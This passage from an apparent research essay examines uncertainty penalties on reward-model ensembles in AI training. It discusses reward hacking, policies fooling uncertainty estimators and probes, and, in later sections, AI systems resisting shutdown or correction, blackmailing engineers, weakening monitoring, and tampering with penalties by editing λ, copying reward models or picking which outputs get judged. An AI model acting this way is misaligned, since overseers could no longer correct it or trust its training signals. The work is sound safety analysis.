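| All five models overrate D | 4 | 7.3, 7.7, 8.0, 8.3, 8.7 |

The scores are identical in both cases, so anything the laboratory calculates from them is identical too. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that adding any amount to an output's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Separating shared error from quality therefore requires either an outside measure of quality or an assumption about the errors.

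Some methods combine imperfect checkers without any true answers, as *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) does for reward models and language-model judges. Afrin and Shihab argue that the missing information has to come from assumptions about how the checkers' errors are related. If a method assumes that checkers err independently, it counts their agreement on a confident but wrong summary as strong evidence that the summary is good.

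### Auditing the ensemble with two outside measures

An expert who reads the paper and grades the summary provides an outside measure, but also makes mistakes. For the five models at ρ = 0.5, the true error variance of the mean is 0.6, and we assume that the expert's grades have an error variance of 0.5.

If the expert's errors are independent of the models', the gap between the mean score and the grade has a variance of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the laboratory would conclude that its ensemble is nearly twice as unreliable as it is. The expert's noise looks like a shared error because the same grade is subtracted from all five scores, which leaves the disagreement between the models unchanged. But the expert might instead share the models' error and overrate confident summaries to the same extent. That error then cancels out of the gap, and the variance is only 0.1. A single noisy measure can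 therefore make the ensemble look either less or more reliable than it is.

Two independent measures solve the first problem. Afrin and Shihab's audit works like this:

1. The policy writes two summaries of each of many papers.
2. The ensemble and both outside measures score every summary.
3. For each measure, the laboratory calculates how much more the ensemble overrates the first summary of a paper than the second.
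4. It multiplies the two results for each paper, halves the product and averages over papers.

Suppose that, by one measure, the ensemble overrates the first summary by 3 points and the second by 1, a difference of 2. By the other, it overrates them by 2.5 and 1, a difference of 1.5. This paper contributes half of 2 × 1.5, or 1.5. Noise in one measure is as likely to raise the product as to lower it, so it averages out and leaves the error variance of the mean. In a simulation where the correct value was 0.625, the two-measure estimate stayed within 0.002 of it at every noise level.

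The audit works only if the two measures' errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. Two experts who both favour confident prose would not meet this condition, because they would tend to make the same errors. Afrin and Shihab recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge model. For the summariser, one measure could be an expert's grade, and the other could be a quiz on the paper for people who have read only the summary.

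Such a pair is harder to find on open-ended tasks. Afrin and Shihab compared the scores of two judge models from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two good measures of quality would agree more often than not, so at least one of the judges was a poor measure on the open-ended prompts.

A guarantee also requires a lot of data. With 80 pairs of mathematics answers, the estimated variance was typically about 0.02, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, which made the guarantee useless. Shrinking the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs, or 200,000 hours of expert reading at two hours per paper. A rough estimate without a guarantee needs far less data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) re-estimated the correlations between judges' errors on a new dataset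 from only 100 trusted labels.

Judges can all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest, even when those correlations are known exactly. For example, three judges might each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two judges' errors. All three are never wrong together if either none or exactly two are wrong on each question, but they are all wrong a quarter of the time if either exactly one or all three are wrong on each question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in real models. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of a set of competition problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The observed figure rests on only 17 problems, but even a few shared errors are enough for a policy to exploit during training.

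### When nobody can check

An expert can check the summariser's outputs, though doing so is expensive. For other outputs, such as a forecast for the next century, nobody can supply even one outside measure in time, so the size of the shared error is unknown. The penalty can still discourage outputs on which the models differ, and the laboratory can limit how hard it optimises. Choosing from 16 outputs instead of 512 lowers Afrin and Shihab's bound by a third, whatever the error variance is. But it also gives up some real improvement, and the size of the bound remains unknown.

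Anything more requires an assumption, for instance that the models' errors on tasks the laboratory can check resemble their errors on tasks it cannot.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Defenders of ensembles can reply that a laboratory could combine models from different companies, instead of five near-copies of one model, and check whatever parts of the work are checkable. This could make the shared error small enough to tolerate. The formulas support the idea, since a lower ρ both reduces the risk and strengthens the warning. Whether it works depends on how different the available models really are.

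Different language models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if their errors had been random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

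In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, but those people often disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

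A panel's effective size, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), is the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the panel's. The table also includes results from Hossain and colleagues and from *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops.

| Source | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
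| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from 3 companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading models | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same 6 plus 5 small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for diversity. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models was only 0.07, so mixing them doubled the panel's effective size. But the small models were much less accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

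Different models can also share an error because they follow the same instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to satisfy written lists of criteria. Strong judges given the lists preferred the trained policy to the original model, but strong judges without them preferred the original. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Adding judges from other companies would not correct this if they all applied the same incomplete list.

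Only a few experiments test diversity in training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with two judges from different companies. If the judges' ratings of an answer differed by more than 30% of the scale, the answer received its group's average reward and so had no effect on the update. This removed about 5% of the answers, and the trained model scored 0.347 on a medical benchmark, compared with 0.339 using the better judge alone and 0.307 using a plain average of the two. Disagreement between varied judges can therefore be useful, although the gain over the better judge was small and another language model did the grading. Training with a different pair of judges gave a score of 0.364, but one of them was also the grader.

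In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) also found an advantage in using a different model. They rewarded a small model for answers to which a second model assigned high probability. The trained model beat its starting version 70% of the time when the second model came from another family, and 63% when it was a copy of the small model. The model from the other family was also larger, which may explain some of the difference, and the study included no long training runs.

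Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, rewarded a model when evaluators thought its answers to school mathematics problems were correct. In long runs with a single evaluator, accuracy rose above 90% and later collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because the model had learned to fill its answers with empty assurances that they were right. Averaging four evaluators from different families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, because the model found assurances that most of the evaluators accepted. Rentschler and Roberts did not penalise disagreement between evaluators, but the evaluators probably disagreed too little by the time accuracy collapsed for a penalty to have much effect.

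Partial checks did much better. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable through the same long training. With 1%, it declined only slightly. This is encouraging for the summariser, since 1% of 5,000 papers is 50, which an expert could read in about 100 hours at two hours each. Grading more summaries of the same papers would take longer, and an expert's grade is less reliable than the answer to a sum.

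The checked problems in that experiment were also the same kind as the unchecked ones, so a bad habit learned on the unchecked problems would have lowered the reward on the checked ones. When a whole class of outputs can't be checked, the checks have to come from different tasks, and a policy could learn to behave well only on those tasks.

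## Can training teach a system to ignore the penalty?

Training can produce a policy that the penalty no longer restrains, even if the policy has no aim of escaping it. The program that computes the penalty runs only during training, so the summariser that the staff use contains neither u nor λ, only the writing habits that the penalised scores produced.

### What the finished model keeps

Different habits can get the same penalised score. Suppose that, with the penalty, the "breakthrough" style of summary C no longer raises the score. The policy may have learned to claim less when a paper's evidence is thin, or it may have learned to avoid a few phrases. If both habits lead to summary B on every training paper, both score 7.0 and training doesn't favour either. On a paper from a new field, the first habit would still produce a careful summary, but the second might allow a new kind of inflated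 claim.

An objective can have many solutions that do equally well but rely on different concepts, a problem that *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls underspecification. What a model learned earlier can determine which solution it adopts. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models went through identical alignment training but adopted different values because they had first learned from different documents about how they should behave. The same uncertainty penalty could likewise leave two summarisers with different habits.

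The laboratory could keep using the penalty after training by choosing each summary with best-of-N on the penalised score. This requires extra scoring for every summary and brings back the winner's curse.

### Finding outputs with low uncertainty

Let e = r̂ − r be the amount by which the proxy overrates an output. The penalised score is then

r̂ − λu = r + (e − λu).

Raising e − λu by one point increases the training score as much as raising true quality by one point. Summary D beat B this way because its error of 8 far exceeded its uncertainty of 0.5. The penalty removes the incentive to write overrated summaries with a high u, but not those with a low u. These can arise when the whole ensemble shares an error or when a few reward models agree by chance.

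Research on image classifiers shows that a search can lower u without reducing the error. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks that make small changes to an image to alter how uncertain the classifier appears. One attack makes the classifier more confident in its wrong answers without changing them, so a system that refers uncertain cases to a person would accept those mistakes. Another makes images unlike anything in the training data look familiar.

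These attackers deliberately target the uncertainty estimate, whereas a policy in training only receives scores for the outputs it writes. But eight summaries of each of 5,000 papers, repeated ten times, would give it 400,000 scores to learn from. Ledda and colleagues point out a more serious limitation, which is that nearly all the published attacks target estimates of aleatoric uncertainty from a single network. These attacks provide much less evidence about how easily a search could manipulate an ensemble's disagreement.

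### When the policy supplies its own uncertainty estimate

An estimator can also use the features that the policy's own network computes while writing. This is cheap, but it gives training a second way to lower the penalty. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters. The average uncertainty is U = Σ π_θ(y) u_θ(y), summed over all possible summaries, and its gradient has two parts:

∇U = Σ u_θ(y) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) ∇u_θ(y).

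When training lowers the penalty, the first part makes uncertain summaries less likely, and the second lowers a summary's uncertainty estimate without changing its text. Fel and colleagues derive the same split for penalties on unwanted concepts.

Suppose u is the distance of a single feature h from its usual value of 5. Summary C has h = 9, so u = 4 and its penalised score is 5.5 with λ = 1. Training could make C rarer, or it could change the network so that C has h = 5. The second change would reduce u to zero and raise C's score to 9.5, more than B could earn even with no uncertainty, although C's text would be the same. A frozen, separate estimator does not depend on θ, so the second part of the gradient is zero and training can reduce the penalty only by changing what the policy writes.

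An intermediate design computes u from the policy's features but blocks the gradient through u. Each update then follows only the first part. The features still change, because the parameters that produce them also produce the text. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's active features during reinforcement learning. Of the features active before or after training, only 72% were active at both times, and the largest changes were in the last layers. An estimator fitted to the original features would gradually become less accurate as they changed, even if no update was optimized to cause this.

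Training against a probe can teach a model either to evade the penalty or to behave better, depending on whether the probe is updated. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's internal features. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, took models that comply with harmful requests and trained them to lower a probe's score, with gradients flowing through the score. When the probe stayed fixed but the features it read could change, the probe soon classified those features as harmless while the answers remained harmful. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much less common and general ability held steady.

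Fel and colleagues froze the features as well, scoring each answer by running it through a frozen copy of the initial policy. At the same level of general ability, the policy trained this way gave less harmful answers than those trained with the continuously updated probes they tested, and probes could still detect harmfulness in it more reliably. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly compared frozen and changing features for a learned addition to the reward. The policy won 90.8% of comparisons on a standard chat benchmark when a frozen network supplied the features and 87.1% when the changing policy did. The frozen network took no extra memory because the KL penalty already requires a copy of the reference policy.

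None of these experiments used an uncertainty penalty, but the gradient has the same two parts whatever the score measures. The ensembles, distance estimators and prediction-error estimators described earlier are separate from the policy, so the problem mainly affects less compute-intensive designs. The entropy reward is an extreme case because its estimate comes entirely from the policy's own word probabilities.

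### Later training without the penalty

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, and a later stage may leave out the penalty. The three summaries show what the exact solution predicts in that case. Suppose the first stage uses λ = 1 and later stages use λ = 0. Every stage uses β = 1, the same proxy reward, and the previous stage's policy as its reference.

| | After the penalised stage | After one more stage | After two more stages |
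|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| B | 55% | 45% | 18% |
| C | 12% | 45% | 81% |

Each stage multiplies a summary's probability by another exponential factor, so the exponents add up. After n stages, of which one had the penalty,

log [π(C) / π(B)] = (1.5n − 3λ) / β.

The proxy's contribution in favor of C grows with every stage, while the uncertainty penalty's contribution stays the same. This is equivalent to using a penalty weight of λ/n in all n stages. If the later stage instead measures its KL penalty from the original reference policy, the first stage has no effect on the optimum, and C goes straight to 77%, as if the laboratory had never used the uncertainty penalty.

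The calculation describes the worst case, in which later training rewards exactly what the penalty discouraged. Real training stops short of the optimum, so caution may last longer than it does in the calculation. A later stage on an unrelated task, such as writing code, may also leave the summaries mostly unchanged.

### A claim that caution makes later training worse

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that conservative early training increases the damage done later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three values of β, the weight that keeps the policy near its reference. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the proxy and correct answers as the true reward. They measured damage by summing, over this second stage, how much the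 proxy's relative gain exceeded the true reward's.

| Conservatism in the first stage | β | Damage score | Average ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| Middle | 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| High | 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage rises with β, but three results can fall in only six orders, so chance alone would produce a steady increase one time in six. The paper gives a p-value below 0.05, which three points cannot support. It also reports no repeated runs, so the difference between 43.0 and 145.8 may be ordinary variation between runs.

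The damage score is also hard to interpret. It divides the proxy and true rewards by their own starting values and counts the gap between the results only when it is positive, so even a large negative gap adds nothing to the score. The gap was mostly negative, which by the paper's definition means the true reward had grown more than the proxy, though the paper interprets it the opposite way. In the low-β run, the gap reached about minus three million. The formula would give a number of that size if none of the first answers were right and about a third of a later batch were, because it would be dividing by almost zero.

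Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β lowers the policy's entropy, narrowing the range of outputs it writes, and that the narrower policy exploits the reward models faster. But the three policies had nearly equal entropies before the second stage, between about 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative one then gained a little. The proof sketch also appears to contradict its claim that entropy never rises with β, because the derivative it reaches is zero or positive, which means that entropy never falls. The results for the three summaries agree with the derivative: raising β from 1 to 1.87 without an uncertainty penalty spreads the policy more evenly and increases its entropy from 0.68 to 0.95.

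Even if this result were sound, it would not settle what happens to an uncertainty penalty, because the experiment used a KL penalty instead. The researchers measured the ensemble's disagreement but did not penalize it. They also kept a KL penalty in the second stage, with a weight proportional to the same β, so the experiment does not show what happens when caution is removed. A cautious first stage could still leave a policy with less variety and therefore fewer ways to improve, but this experiment provides very little evidence for that.

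### How far trained behaviour carries over

Better evidence on what a model retains comes from training that targets behaviour directly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time. The researchers tried several kinds of training data:

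- About 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%.
- Examples of the same kind in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%, and almost three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.
- Conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice did as well as that larger set, with one twenty-eighth of the text.

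Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is better is often more effective than only demonstrating it. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although this material looked nothing like the test.

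An uncertainty penalty resembles the least successful kind of data because it lowers the scores of particular outputs without explanation. The resulting caution may be just as narrow. The laboratory could add examples that explain the caution, such as one showing why a trial with twelve patients cannot support a claim about everyone with the disease. Kutasov and colleagues' results make this worth trying, but their experiments did not test caution about uncertain rewards.

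Kutasov and colleagues also found that the improvements from the documents survived later reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, but the later training targeted harmlessness, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Returning a summariser to training on the unpenalised proxy would push it in the opposite direction. They acknowledge that their methods would not reduce the risk of a model learning to exploit rewards in environments that encourage it.

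Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is less optimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who had to try many datasets to find ones that generalised well. Lindsey also notes that a recent Claude model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to tell from a model's written reasoning whether it avoided a claim because the evidence was weak or because it had learned to avoid the wording.

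Testing can compare policies but cannot cover every situation, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though models with better test results still tended to do better in real use. Auditing the summariser on papers from a field left out of training would therefore help show which of two policies is more cautious, but not how either will behave in the next unfamiliar field.

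### Keeping the penalty effective

A frozen, separate estimator prevents training from lowering u by changing the policy's features. Its weakness is that the policy can keep searching for the estimator's mistakes while the estimator learns nothing from the search. Its knowledge also becomes outdated. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) analyses reward models that score a partial solution by the chance that the policy will finish it correctly. If q₁ is that chance for the policy that produced the training data and q₂ the chance for the policy now in use, the error of the score r̂ is

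r̂ − q₂ = (r̂ − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

Suppose the old policy finishes 80% of such solutions correctly and the new one 50%. A reward model that learned the old rate perfectly now overestimates the success rate by 30 percentage points. The members of an ensemble trained on the same data would all predict 80%, so they would not disagree and there would be no warning. The summariser avoids this error because the quality of a finished summary does not depend on which policy wrote it. Its estimator becomes outdated only when the policy starts writing kinds of summary that no reader has judged.

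Retraining the estimator on the policy's new outputs addresses this if someone judges those outputs. Libon and colleagues could keep updating their probes with the same 1,500 labelled answers because the labels stayed correct as the features changed. But if the policy starts writing a new kind of summary, the old labels can't be used to tell whether those summaries are good, so someone has to judge them.

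Retraining an uncertainty measure without labels can even remove its warning that the policy has drifted. Suppose a laboratory using Miao and colleagues' distance replaced the reference policy's average and covariance with the current policy's. With 128 features, the average squared distance of the current policy's outputs would be 128 by definition, however far the policy had drifted. Yu and colleagues' predictor would have a similar problem, since training it on the new outputs would make them look familiar.

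Adding the outputs that fool the estimator to its training data should help more. In classifiers, Ledda and colleagues found that adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, narrows the range of uncertainty values an attacker can reach. But Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared many such defences and found that several made classifiers more accurate under attack but made their uncertainty worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the remaining errors could pass as confident answers. Their own method trains the uncertainty estimate along with the answers and improved both. A laboratory that retrains its reward models should therefore test again whether u ranks the errors correctly, even if the scores have become more accurate.

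Keeping the penalty in every stage prevents the dilution in the three-summary calculation, but it can make the outputs less useful. *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) describes a system that was rewarded for low uncertainty as it learned to summarise biomedical data.

| Uncertainty reward | Correct claims | Useful claims, internal dataset | Useful claims, cancer dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
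| None | 27% | | |
| From the start | 64% | 30% | 25% |
| Only after an early phase | 67% | 50% | 41% |

Using the reward from the start more than doubled the share of correct claims but led to shallow summaries. Delaying it gave the system time to explore and improved both measures, though the summaries remained conservative. Delay is riskier when the main reward is an unreliable proxy, because the policy may learn to exploit that proxy in the early phase.

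Each training stage also needs an uncertainty estimate suited to its own reward. An ensemble that judges summaries cannot measure the uncertainty of a customer support score, so a team that adds a customer support stage has to build and audit another estimator. The penalty then lasts only as long as every later team includes it and the system itself cannot remove it.

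## Could a capable system remove the penalty, and what would prevent it?

A capable system could remove the penalty if it had access to the code that applies it and a goal that the penalty made harder to reach. Four things have to be true together:

1. The system can change the penalty, for example by editing the weight λ, the training data or the network that computes u.
2. It can predict what the change would do.
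3. It plans towards a goal, instead of only producing the kinds of output that training reinforced.
4. Removing the penalty serves that goal better than keeping it.

The summariser has no such access, because it receives a paper and returns a page of text. But the laboratory might use a coding agent to maintain its training program, and that agent could set λ to zero by editing one line. Whether it would have a reason to do so depends on how it compares a future with the penalty to one without it.

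### Judging the change by the old goal or the new one

Suppose a system has to choose between two actions (the numbers are again made up). Action X has a proxy reward of 10 and a penalty of 6, so its penalised score is 4. Action Y has a proxy reward of 7 and a penalty of 1, so its penalised score is 6. The system chooses Y, but a successor without the penalty would choose X.

| | Keep the penalty | Remove the penalty |
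|---|---|---|
| Action the successor chooses | Y | X |
| Value by the present objective | 6 | 4 |
| Score recorded afterwards | 6 | 10 |

Removing the penalty would lose two points by the system's present objective but add four to its recorded score, so a system keeps the penalty if it judges by its present objective and removes it if it aims for the highest recorded score.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove general versions of both results in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Their model lets an agent replace its own goal at any moment, which deliberately overstates what a real system could do. A "realistic" agent predicts how its successor will act and rates the results by its present goal. Judged by its original goal, its later choices are therefore always as good as if it had never changed itself. A "hedonistic" agent rates each future moment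 by the goal it will have at that moment, so its best plan is to adopt a goal that every situation satisfies completely.

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it submit a command that sets its goal to a constant value of 1. The hedonistic agent submits the command and then only has to stop people from changing the goal back. By the same logic, a system that aims for a high recorded score would replace its score with the largest number the record can hold, rather than just remove the penalty.

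An agent can also overlook that changing itself will change its later actions. It would expect to keep choosing Y whether or not it deleted the penalty, so it would value both options at 6 and be indifferent between them. It might then delete the penalty for a trivial reason, such as to avoid running five reward models.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent, which judges changes by its present goal, also resists corrections to a mistaken goal. Suppose readers examine many outputs like X and find them good, so the laboratory wants to cut X's penalty from 6 to 1. The updated system would choose X, which the old objective values at only 4, so a realistic agent would resist the update. Everitt and colleagues add that if designers intend the goal to change as the agent learns, a realistic agent will try to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. A goal of penalising whatever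 the latest evidence leaves uncertain would remove this conflict, but the laboratory would first have to get the system to adopt that goal.

### Which goal does training produce?

The theorems take the agent's goal as given. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning creates the hedonistic incentive, because designers build such agents to maximise the reward they receive at each moment. But a trained network's goal need not be its training score. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment that rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were always scarcer than chests in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

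*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a trained model almost never satisfies its training objective exactly, for three reasons. The network cannot represent the ideal solution exactly, the training data are a limited sample, and training stops before it finds the best fit to them. The limited sample matters most here, because many goals can fit the same data.

One of those goals would defeat the protection in the table. Suppose training produces a system whose goal is a high r̂, and which avoids penalties only because they interfere with that goal. This system values X at 10 and Y at 7, so judging by its present goal leads it to remove the penalty. A system that preserves its goal will protect the penalty only if the penalty is part of that goal. Behaviour in training might not distinguish the r̂-seeking system from one whose goal includes the penalty, since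 both choose Y as long as the penalty applies. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, but such behaviour could come from several goals or from a mistake.

### When the uncertainty runs out

A system might also leave its safeguards alone because it is unsure what people want and expects them to know better. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it doesn't know how large the benefit U of the action would be. If h(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, the robot gains

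Δ = E[h(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

by asking instead of following its own best guess. A person who always decides correctly approves the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so Δ is never below zero.

Suppose the action is removing the penalty. The table gives its expected benefit when the system considers every value in a range equally likely. The first two ranges come from a hotel-booking example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025). The last column adds a person who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

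| Possible benefit | Act without asking | Ask a person who is always right | Ask a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 15.4 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 36.4 |
| 30 to 50 | 40 | 40 | 36 |

In the first row, asking is clearly better, even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. In the second, the system is 90% sure that the action is good, and acting alone is better if the person's error rate is just over 1%. In the third, the system is certain that the action is good, so asking adds nothing, even if the person never makes mistakes.

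Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the same trade-off for a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[h′(U)] − |μ| · P(the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool illustrates the second term, because it should not offer its passenger an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, when people have limited rationality, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain.

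Designers can't solve this by making the system as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the system is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that exaggerating it makes the system ask more but achieve less.

Pessimism can also make a system less likely to ask. Neth points out that the argument assumes an agent that maximises its average result, whereas agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid information because it might mislead them. In the second row, if the system's best estimate of the person's error rate is 1% but the rate could be as high as 10%, asking is worth 40.09 under the best estimate, so the system asks, but only 36.4 under the worst case, so it acts alone. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does not depend on this calculation because it has a separate rule for when to let its mentor act, which a penalty on uncertain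 outputs does not include.

Even if asking is worthwhile at first, the system may learn enough to stop. The website Arbital describes this in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an argument that *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. Suppose two goals remain possible, and the system believes that people know which is right. Made-up values show the problem:

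- Pursuing a compromise between the two goals achieves 4.
- Shutting down and letting people pursue the right goal achieves 6.
- Avoiding shutdown, learning which goal is right and then pursuing it achieves 9.

With only the first two options, the system shuts down willingly. The third gives it a reason to resist before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will learn. In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the person's decision is the only source of information about the goal. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

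If the system would learn the right goal, its resistance would do little harm, as Arbital's argument allows. The resistance is dangerous when the possibilities the system considers don't include what people want. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is uncertain only about people's favourite colour, so it has no reason to ask them anything more once it learns the colour.

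An agent that averages over its possible rewards, and can learn nothing more about them, acts as if the average were certain. An uncertainty penalty is better in this respect because it lowers X's score for as long as the doubt remains. But the penalty shrinks if the reward models come to agree on a shared error. If X's penalty falls from 6 to 0.5, X scores 9.5 and the system chooses it, whether or not the models are right.

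### Lowering the uncertainty without removing the penalty

A penalty on u also rewards anything that makes u smaller. The desirable way to reduce u is through learning. If readers judged outputs like X and confirmed their quality, X's penalty might fall to 1, raising its score to 9. But a system could score higher by interfering with the measurement. If it copied one reward model over the other four, all five would always agree, so u would be zero and X would score 10 immediately.

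A system that judges actions by its present objective may still remove the penalty by tampering with the uncertainty estimator. If the objective is r̂ minus λ times whatever number the estimator produces, making the estimator produce a lower number raises the score without changing the objective. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorem. It shows that the chess agent would not replace its goal, but it does not rule out the agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

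Training can only penalize the measured u, so tampering with that measurement could reduce the penalty. If the goal instead referred to how doubtful the proxy reward really is, tampering would gain nothing, because X would still incur its penalty of 6. A system could also lower u without touching any code, by choosing which examples of X the readers judge. If readers receive only the most persuasive examples, reward models trained on their judgements may agree that X is good.

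### Would an unpredictable successor discourage the change?

A system might avoid changing itself because it could not trust the result. Salib, a law professor, argues that the usual reasons for people to be wary of building a more capable AI apply equally to an AI deciding whether to improve itself. The successor might develop different goals and be better at pursuing them.

Giving the successor the same training objective would not solve the problem. Salib imagines an AI that was rewarded in training for making paper clips but learned to value bending metal. It trains a better version on the same objective, and the new version discovers that casting is more efficient. The successor makes more paper clips but bends no metal, so it fails by the original AI's goal.

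For example, suppose the present system scores 6 by its own goal, and a retrained version would score 8 if it kept that goal and 0 if it did not. Retraining is then worthwhile by that goal only if the chance of keeping it is above 75%.

Salib expects AI systems to become able first to recognise this danger, then to improve themselves, and only later to guarantee a successor's goals. If so, a system of roughly human ability would hold back from improving itself, and progress would level off for a time unless people continued to push it. The evidence comes from 2024, when GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not very good at machine-learning research. Systems have since become much better at that research, but people still direct their development, so this progress does not directly test what a system would choose for itself.

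Commenters on a shorter version that Salib posted on the Alignment Forum suggested safer ways to improve:

- The system could add faster hardware or outside tools, such as a calculator, without altering its own network.
- It could make temporary copies of itself and delete them after each task.
- It could change itself in small steps, test each one and keep backups.

Salib agrees that some improvements carry less risk but expects them to bring smaller gains. Backups might not help either, because a version whose goals had changed would keep them rather than restore the old ones.

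Removing an uncertainty penalty can be one of the safer changes for a system to make. If the laboratory uses the penalty only to choose among finished summaries, setting λ to zero doesn't change the network that writes them, so it creates no successor with unpredictable goals. Salib's argument applies better to retraining the network without the penalty. But a system that distrusts successors may also distrust the ones people build. Salib suggests that AI systems might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. They would have the same reason to block a laboratory trying to add or correct a penalty.

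### An estimator outside the system's reach

The most direct protection is to deny the system access to the penalty. The laboratory would keep the reward models, their training data, λ and the score records on machines that the system cannot alter, and require a person to approve changes. This works whatever the system's goal is, which is important when nobody knows what goal training produced.

This works only if the separation is complete. A coding agent that can't edit λ might still edit a program that reads λ, or persuade the person who approves changes. The system also must not choose which of its outputs the readers judge. Everitt and colleagues doubt that people could keep highly intelligent agents from finding ways to modify themselves, and consider it more robust to build agents that don't want to. Even complete separation only protects the measurement from tampering. The system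 can still search for outputs whose scores are too high and uncertainty too low.

### Training without a reward for consequences

Another approach is to train a system so that it never develops a reason to interfere. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose this for a system that only estimates the probability that statements are true. The paper comes from the research organisation LawZero and several universities. The design has three parts:

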